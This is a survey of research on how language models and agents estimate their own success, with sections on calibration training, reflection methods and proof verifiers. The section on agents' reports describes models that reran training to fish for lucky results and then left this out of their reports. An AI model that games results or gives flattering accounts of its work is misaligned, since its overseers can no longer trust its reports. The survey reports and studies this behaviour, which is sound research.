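For all three models, estimates made before seeing the finished solution had a slightly higher AUROC than estimates made after, though with 100 tasks none of these differences is statistically significant.

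Estimates made during the work were no better. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%. It fell by 46 points in attempts that succeeded and 38 points in attempts that failed, so a system that stopped when confidence dropped would have abandoned many attempts that went on to succeed.

In the last column, the second instance had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. In one case, an ordinary review gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success. The search for bugs found that another function would still leave out the new field, and the estimate was 25%. The change failed. For Claude and Gemini, the search lowered estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones, although this difference could be due to chance. For GPT, it lowered both about equally, by 12 and 11 points. Recalibrating GPT's ordinary estimates reduced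 their ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search. The search also cost about twice as much as an ordinary review. A written critique can therefore add information to a score, but sometimes it only lowers the score.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested ten models on 500 programming tasks and had each model estimate its own chance of success after every tool use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, whereas the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 in the other study fell. The reason for this difference is unclear because the two studies used different models, tasks, prompts and raters. Only four of the ten models ranked their attempts by chance of success significantly more accurately after finishing than after the first step.

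### Training a percentage against the outcome

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to better estimate its chance of success. With each action, the agent writes a percentage for the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. Reinforcement learning rewards each estimate by 1 minus its Brier score. The score depends on the outcome of the whole attempt, so a sensible action in a failed attempt still counts as a failure. Previous methods mostly trained confidence in a single answer or in the current step.

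The first experiments used recordings of the untrained agent. At each recorded point, the model produced an action and a percentage, but the action did not affect what happened next. The table shows how well several signals predicted the outcome of the recorded attempt, measured by AUROC. The last three rows show the results after a statistical correction for the step's position and the length of the output.

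| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Step position and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Stated confidence, untrained, corrected | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Stated confidence, trained, corrected | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
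| Token entropy, untrained, corrected | 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.810 |

Training raised the AUROC of stated confidence in all three environments. After training, the tenth of steps with the highest stated confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before training.

Part of this gain came from the model learning to give a percentage. Hathidara counted a missing or unreadable rating as 50%, and in a test on WebShop only 8% of the untrained model's outputs contained a usable rating. Among steps with a rating, the untrained model's AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld, so the improvement there was smaller than it appears in the table.

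In ALFWorld and TextWorld, position and length alone predicted success better than the trained confidence. One reason is that failed attempts often run longer, so a late step is more likely to come from one. The corrected figures show that the trained confidence also contained other information, which the untrained confidence almost entirely lacked.

Token entropy, which requires no training, beat the trained confidence in ALFWorld with or without the correction. The trained confidence was better in TextWorld, and the two were equal in WebShop after the correction, though the WebShop data contained only about 20 successes. A system with access to token probabilities could therefore get much of the benefit without training. After training, entropy fell to 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in WebShop, so training could remove a useful signal from a system that already relies on entropy.

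The exact form of the reward mattered little. On WebShop, six forms produced AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, while training on the task alone produced 0.559. One of the six used the unsquared gap between score and outcome, which rewards exaggerated scores. AUROC doesn't measure whether this distorted the scale of the scores.

### Calibration and success in live tasks

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, six per task, using four versions of the reward. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115.

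Much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, and training lowered the average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054. The ratings were somewhat more useful in the first three steps, where the success rate was 20.1%. For those steps, a constant forecast of 20.1% would have a Brier score of 0.161, and the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157.

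AUROC in the first three steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. It reached 0.708 for a control agent that was rewarded for completing tasks and formatting its rating correctly, but not for the rating's accuracy. Hathidara separated comparisons between tasks from comparisons between attempts at the same task.

| AUROC in live ALFWorld | Untrained | Trained, four versions |
|---|---|---|
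| First action only, all attempts | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| First three steps, between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| First three steps, between attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

The clearest change was in the rating the agent gave at its first action, before the environment gave any feedback. When the untrained agent always chose its most probable token, it wrote 50% for all 64 tasks. After training, its first rating partly distinguished tasks it would solve from tasks it would fail. Its ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task did not clearly change, but only 15 to 20 tasks had both kinds of attempt.

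Training did not improve the agent's completion rate, which was 20.1% before and 18.9% to 20.3% after. The agent did get better at identifying promising early steps. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. It did not get better at selecting whole tasks. If it had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it would have succeeded in 36.2% of them before training and 34.9% to 36.2% after. All these rates come from completed attempts, so the experiment did not test an agent that stops or asks for help when its confidence is low.

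In live TextWorld, task success rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. Training also rewarded success directly, so the rise doesn't show that better ratings led to better actions. Ratings in the first three steps became slightly better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, but their AUROC was 0.506, which is still at chance. In live WebShop, there were too few successes to judge the ratings.

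### Scoring the record of a whole attempt

A separate calibrator can also estimate an agent's chance of success without any change to the agent. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) compute 48 features from the token probabilities in the record of an attempt. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, others how much it varies within a step, and the rest cover the first and last steps and the overall shape of the attempt, such as the number of steps. The calibrator is a formula, fitted to attempts with known outcomes, that converts a weighted sum of these features to a probability of success. One version uses only the most useful features.

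The agents in these tests could write and run Python code to use tools. The table compares the shorter version with two other signals on simple factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Signal | ECE, SimpleQA | ECE, GPQA | ECE, HLE | AUROC, SimpleQA | AUROC, GPQA | AUROC, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
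| Token probability in the last step, recalibrated | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.698 | 0.610 | 0.628 |
| Selected features of the whole attempt | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

On HLE, the calibrator cut ECE from 0.656 to 0.031 but raised AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.644, so it mostly corrected the scale of the confidence scores. The comparison with stated confidence favors the calibrator, because only it had learned from known outcomes. Recalibrated token probability is a fairer baseline, and the calibrator's AUROC on GPQA was still about 0.10 higher.

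The method needs relatively few examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on 100 to 400 SimpleQA attempts, it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks trained on the same data. A version trained on several datasets also had the lowest ECE on GAIA, a set of tool-use tasks outside its training data. However, because these scores describe finished attempts, they can help a system decide whether to accept an answer, but not which action to take next.

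### Reflection without a score

An agent can also use self-evaluation to choose its next action without giving a number. In ReAct, a common method, the agent writes a thought about what to do next before each action. Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, found that these thoughts strongly influence the action that follows, even when they are wrong. In ALFWorld, the average entropy of a Llama model's next action fell from 1.23 without a thought to 0.30 with one, so the model had nearly settled on a single action.

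An alternative, ReflAct, has the agent first describe its situation in relation to the goal. In one example, an agent tries to cool a lettuce with a fridge while standing at a countertop, and nothing happens. In its next reflection, it notes that it must be at the fridge to do this, then goes there and succeeds.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, ReflAct | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, ReflAct |
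|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 60.5 | 27.5 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3 | 83.6 | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0 | 66.4 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 93.3 | 55.9 | 57.8 |

The smaller Llama model's success rate in ALFWorld more than doubled, but most other gains were modest. The larger Llama model completed about three more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks.

Kim and colleagues tested which part of the reflection helped by having the smaller Llama model write other kinds of text before acting. In ALFWorld, the model completed 28.4% of tasks when it stated only its situation, 20.9% when it stated only the goal and 29.9% when it stated both. Adding a thought about the next action raised the last figure to 39.6%, compared with 60.5% for ReflAct. The benefit therefore seems to come from relating the situation to the goal, not just from writing more or repeating the goal.

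Reflecting during the task also helped more than reflecting afterwards. In ALFWorld and a set of text adventure games, ReflAct agents did better on their first attempt than ReAct agents did after using Reflexion to criticize their failed attempts and try again. Adding Reflexion to ReflAct raised GPT-4o's success rate in ALFWorld only from 93.3% to 94.8%.

A module described as self-reflection may also rely heavily on exact checks. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira, 2026) adds such a module to a ScienceWorld agent. Before each action, a rule-based filter checks whether the proposed action is on the environment's list of valid actions, and repairs or drops it if not. Other rules detect when the agent is stuck, and a language model can then suggest a short list of corrective actions.

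The module raised the success rate from 24.0% to 41.3%. In an average attempt, the filter dropped 20 proposals, while the language model intervened 1.35 times. Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira conclude that most of the gain came from the filter, though they didn't test the filter alone. When they raised the limit on the language model's interventions from three per attempt to six, the average score fell from 64.3 to 53.0, close to the 51.7 of the agent without the module.

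The module did not help with every kind of task. On tasks of medium length, the success rate was 11.9% with and without it, though the average score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose slightly. Scores fell on 6 of the 30 tasks. The largest drop was on a long task, from 26.1 to 10.8, but the score on another long task rose from 24.6 to 70.6. Each task had at most ten variations, so chance could explain some of these differences.

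### What agents report about their own work

People often judge an agent's work on long projects by its final report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training method for language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to run experiments. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's did not improve performance.

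Both models overstated their results in their reports. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. They recognized in their working notes that this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both models also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or drew on existing work.

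The working notes evaluated the work more accurately than the reports did, so this problem differs from failing to detect an error. A confidence figure in the report might have been just as misleading. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. They conclude that people would have to check the work carefully, which reduces the value of delegating it.

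### Evidence on planning, reflection and selective action

Kim and colleagues also tested agents that wrote one plan at the start and then acted without further reasoning. GPT-4o completed 85.8% of ALFWorld tasks this way, about the same as with a thought before every action (85.1%) and more than with no written reasoning (76.1%). The smaller Llama model did not benefit as consistently. In ScienceWorld, it completed 14.7% of tasks with an initial plan and 27.5% with a thought before every action. Written planning can therefore help, but these studies don't show whether labels or calibrated scores are better for judging plans, because none of them compared the two formats in agents choosing between several plans.

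ReflAct provides more direct evidence on reflection. It improved success without any scores, so an agent does not need a calibrated number to benefit from written reflection. But Kim and colleagues did not test an agent that received a score, either alone or with the reflection. They also did not test whether an agent could use its reflections to decide when to give up.

When a model chooses which tasks to attempt, it matters how confident it must be before accepting one. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. Many models accepted too many contracts because they overestimated their chances of success, though their decisions were broadly rational given those estimates.

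After seeing the results of earlier contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so the gain came from being more selective rather than from ranking contracts better. Its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate and therefore did not fully reflect its increased caution. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate and continued to earn about nothing.

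An agent also needs a realistic view of its general abilities when it chooses work. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) ran quick experiments and found that recent models underestimate their capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an overall capability index. Models barely changed their estimates when they could search the web and test themselves with code. Most of the changes came from a model working out when its training data ended and assuming it was a model released after that date.

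These results are consistent with the overconfidence in programming tasks, because a model can underestimate its overall ability and still overestimate its chance of completing a particular task. They also suggest that a system should calibrate an agent's estimates against its record on similar tasks, since even an agent that can test itself may learn little from those tests.

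## Training models on scores, on critiques and on both

Researchers can use a record of past attempts to correct a model's estimates after it makes them, or to train the model itself. Such training has two purposes, and success at one doesn't imply success at the other. One is to make stated confidence match how often the model is right, as Hathidara did with an agent's forecasts of its own success. The other is to improve the model's reasoning by giving it scores, critiques or both as feedback on its attempts.

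### A penalty for misplaced confidence

Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and confident errors cost no more than hesitant ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, then

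reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 |

A wrong answer therefore costs nine times as much at 90% as at 30%.

A model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, but this would not increase its expected reward. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². Honest confidence makes the last term zero, and the remaining *p*² is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An honest 50% receives 0.25 on average, while the deliberate error receives zero. A logarithmic penalty can favor the deliberate error, even though the logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule. With that penalty, an honest 50% would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which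 is less than the deliberate error's zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Some versions of the model wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a confidence score.

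| Training and prompt | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

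On HotpotQA, adding the written analysis to ordinary training reduced ECE by only 0.03, while changing the reward reduced it by 0.28 even without the analysis. Using both worked best. The comparison is imperfect because the RLCR model wrote analyses throughout its training and left them out only in this test.

The fall in ECE also overstates how much more informative the model's confidence became. On HotpotQA, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.24 for a constant confidence of 62.1%. Its AUROC was 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 obtained from the answer's token probabilities in the model with ordinary training. RLCR therefore mainly corrected the scale of the model's confidence on familiar questions. It did more to rank correct answers above incorrect ones on the six other sets, where its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.54 before training and 0.50 after ordinary training. Its ECE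 on those sets was still large, at 0.21.

A separate grader remained competitive on mathematics. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether solutions were correct. It had the same ECE (0.10) as RLCR trained on mathematical problems, but ranked solutions better (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR caught up when the model first learned to imitate 500 uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1, but this reduced its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

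### Scoring every percentage at once

RLCR learns only from the number that the model happens to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the probability *q*ᵢ that the model gives to each number *i* from 0 to 100 just before it writes one. Their loss is the average Brier score over all these numbers:

loss = Σ *q*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)²

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing "90" and a 40% chance of writing "30", and its answer is wrong. The loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.52, and training lowers it by moving probability towards "30". Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. Training requires only a record of which answers were correct, not target percentages.

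The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on four other sets: arithmetic, trivia, common misconceptions and questions with implicit reasoning steps.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA, before | ECE, HotpotQA, after | ECE, other sets, before | ECE, other sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

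As with RLCR, part of the gain carried over to new kinds of questions. The gain was smaller on school arithmetic, where Llama's ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.13 and Qwen's stayed at 0.13.

Models trained only to give their confidence as percentages also ranked answers better than untrained models when both used the labels "high", "medium" and "low". The trained models' labels ranked answers slightly less well than their percentages did. This fits the finding by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues that labels and numbers seem to draw on the same stored evaluation.

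### Models that rarely write low numbers

Saturation, where nearly all of a model's confidence scores are high, can limit what this kind of training achieves. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 50%. Even the wrong answers mostly had high confidence scores.

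Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model tries. Suppose a model writes a percentage with probability π, that percentage earns an average reward of *u*, and the average reward over all the percentages it writes is *J*. The training signal for that percentage is then π(*u* − *J*). If "30%" is the best choice but the model writes it only once in a hundred attempts, the signal is a hundredth of the difference in reward. ConfTuner's loss considers every number at once, but it has the same factor of π, so its signal for unlikely percentages is also weak.

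When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The trained model still had a higher average AUROC on eight mathematical test sets than the original model, 0.82 compared with 0.72. But its confidence responded weakly to difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model writes 50 solutions to each question, and each solution gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the solution's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 40% of the solutions are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average target is still 40%. The training set contains equally many examples of every target value, and the model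 learns only the confidence, not the reasoning, from wrong solutions. Adding this stage before RLCR reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with four ways of expressing confidence, so words and numbers can be compared after the same training.

| Format | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
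|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low", "medium" or "high" | 0.159 | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.677 |
| A digit from 0 to 9 | 0.141 | 0.841 | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| A multiple of 5% | 0.121 | 0.861 | 0.193 | 0.712 |
| Any whole percentage | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The three verbal labels ranked answers least well, but this may be because the scale was coarse, not because it used words. Ten digits closed about two thirds of the gap in mathematics, and increasing the number of percentages from 21 to 101 barely improved the ranking. The best human forecasters in the rounding study could likewise distinguish only about 11 levels. A test with ten or twenty well-ordered phrases would show whether using words has any disadvantage in itself.

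Percentages also weren't better calibrated than labels in every condition. With RLCR alone, labels had an ECE of 0.24 on the other subjects, compared with 0.33 for percentages.

### What models learn about their own accuracy

Good calibration scores don't show what a model has learned to detect. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict how much probability they would give to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. The models made this prediction before answering, and a probe read it from their activations. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

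The predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the models' true accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the models stated before training. To see what lay behind this, Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers:

consistency = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of options)

Consistency is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads it evenly. It does not measure whether the favoured option is right. A model that gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

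Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on new medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The difference seems to come from how closely the test resembles the training data, since the arithmetic problems were much like those in training, while the medical test used separate specialties such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic had to predict their accuracy in science or medicine, their predictions also switched to tracking consistency.

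Consistency is a useful guide in subjects where a model performs well, because its firm answers are mostly right. It fails on errors that the model makes every time. In the medical test, Qwen's predictions never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess, although its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable by the model itself, because its false beliefs can be as firm as its true ones.

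Calibration training is therefore weakest on unfamiliar tasks, where confident errors would do the most harm if a system acts on its own confidence. Lowering a threshold wouldn't catch these errors, since they receive high scores. The system would need checked examples from the new task or an outside check. However, the experiment covers only factual recall and simple calculation without written reasoning, and working through a problem might reveal a contradiction that isn't apparent in a model's first answer.

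### Learning from written feedback without scores

Training can also use feedback to make a model reason better, usually after a program reduces the feedback to a single number. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this discards useful information. The comments "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become 0.8, although they call for different changes. The researchers add that mixed or uncertain comments have no obvious numerical value, and that praise is easier to get on easy tasks, which distorts training on a mixture of tasks.

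Their alternative trains a model to produce a response when given a question and the comment that response received, such as "correct but verbose". After training, a user puts a favourable comment before a new question. Ideally, the probability of each response is then proportional to its original probability multiplied by the chance that it would receive that comment. Suppose a model writes solution A 80% of the time and solution B 20% of the time, and a reviewer would call A "correct and clear" in 10% of cases and B in 90%. With that comment in the prompt, the products are 0.08 for A and 0.18 for B, so the model should write B 69% of the time.

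GPT-5-nano commented on answers by Qwen2.5-7B. In a second stage, Qwen wrote new answers to prompts that contained favourable comments, and was trained again on the comments that these answers received. One baseline learned only from correct answers. Another was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares the scores of several answers to the same question. GPT-5-nano also provided the scores for GRPO.

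| Training | Mathematics, five sets | General reasoning, three sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO with scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The model had clearly learned what the comments meant. On one set of mathematical problems it answered 68.5% correctly after a favourable comment and 17.1% after an unfavourable one.

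But comments led the best baseline by only 0.3 points, and changing the batch size alone moved the result for comments by 3.4 points. If scores discarded much that matters for accuracy, comments should have won by a wide margin. The experiment therefore shows that written feedback can work about as well as scores, not that it works better.

Luo and colleagues still used scores to decide which comments counted as favourable, and they used known answers to pick one right and one wrong response per question for the first stage. When the favourable comments included praise for brevity, the model's answers became shorter and shorter and training became unstable. The study did not test self-evaluation, because GPT-5-nano wrote all the feedback.

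### Critiques combined with a numerical reward

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that after reinforcement learning with scores, Qwen2.5-7B still got about 29% of its training questions wrong in all four attempts. They then had the model revise these attempts with different kinds of feedback. It solved 7.1% of these questions when told only that its solution was incorrect, 6.9% when also given the correct final answer, and 55.4% when given step-by-step critiques by GPT-4o.

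The gain evidently came from the explanation, since knowing the answer was not enough. But the critiques could also describe a correct method, as the published example does, so part of the gain may come from GPT-4o passing mathematical knowledge to a weaker model.

The training method Critique-GRPO uses both critiques and scores. The model first writes several solutions to a question. If all are wrong, it revises them using critiques. It then trains on the original solutions and one revised solution, with a reward of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. The method gives extra weight to correct revisions that the model would have been unlikely to write unaided. The model gets no critiques at test time. The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of problems.

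| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO with scores only | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Critique-GRPO, told only "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, also told the answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, critiques by GPT-4o | 47.1% | 68.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, the model's own critiques | not reported | 68.1% |

Training Qwen3-8B with full critiques improved on ordinary GRPO by 4.5 points. The verdict alone produced about half of this gain, so the content of the critiques accounts for roughly the other half. More detail didn't always help, and critiques three times as long reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average from 47.1% to 46.0%.

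The last row is the closest to a test of self-evaluation in words. Qwen3-8B gained almost as much from its own critiques as from GPT-4o's, so knowledge from a stronger model can't explain the whole effect. The size of the gain is uncertain because nearly two thirds of the improvement over GRPO came from eight additional correct answers on two small competition sets, with 30 and 40 problems.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why critiques should speed up learning. If a solution has ten steps with four options each, a model told only whether the whole solution is right may have to try about a million combinations (4¹⁰). Feedback that always identifies the first wrong step reduces this to at most 40 attempts. The argument assumes that the feedback is correct, and it depends on locating the error, which an accurate score for each step could do equally well. A suggested correction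 would reduce the number of attempts further, but a score cannot provide one.

### A model that grades its own proofs

Rewarding correct final answers doesn't work for mathematical proofs, because the reasoning itself is the answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained one model to write a proof, analyse its weaknesses and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

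The researchers first trained a verifier, a grader that writes a critique before its score. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and theirs. With this reward alone, a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore scored the verifier's critiques too, and the researchers used these scores to train a second grader, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of its critique, so a correct score with an invented reason received little reward. The average quality of the critiques, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained equally accurate.

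The model that writes proofs receives a similar reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis

The verifier supplies the proof score, and the formula applies only if the response has the required format. If a proof has a fatal flaw and the model rates it as perfect, both terms are zero. If the model identifies the flaw and explains it correctly, the reward is 0.24. A perfect proof with a sound self-analysis receives 1, so the model gets the highest reward by finding and repairing flaws before finishing.

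The reward depends on how closely the score matches an outside grade. It doesn't make the score a calibrated probability, because it uses the unsquared distance between the two, which encourages exaggerated scores.

As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples, and expert grading became slow. The researchers replaced it with repeated checks, in which the verifier analysed each proof many times and the meta-verifier reviewed any reported flaws. A proof received the lowest score from these analyses if the meta-verifier upheld enough of the analyses that gave that score. It received a score of 1 if the meta-verifier upheld none of the reported flaws. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or removed them from the data set. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely.

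The finished model used scores to select proofs and critiques to revise them. For each of the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and analysed each proof 64 times. A program kept the proofs with the highest average scores. Each analysis gave one of only three scores, so averaging allowed a much finer ranking. The model then revised each selected proof using individual analyses, preferably ones that reported flaws. Expert graders found that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the genuine flaws in its proofs.

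These results are strong evidence that training can make written self-evaluation useful. But Shao and colleagues did not compare the full system with versions that used only scores or only critiques, so the contribution of each is unknown. The reliability of the self-evaluation also depends on the experts' grades used to train the first verifier and the meta-verifier.

Several systems from 2026 combine the same elements. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, which has separate components for generating, verifying and revising proofs. Aletheia extends the approach to research-level mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also rewards a verifier for the quality of its analysis as well as for the right verdict, and accepts a proof only if the verifier approves it in all eight independent checks.

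Accepting a proof only if it passes all eight checks reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. Suppose the checks are independent. If each has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that all eight miss it is about 6%. But if each also has a 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, the system accepts only 66% of sound proofs. The 6% figure is too low for flaws that the verifier consistently overlooks.
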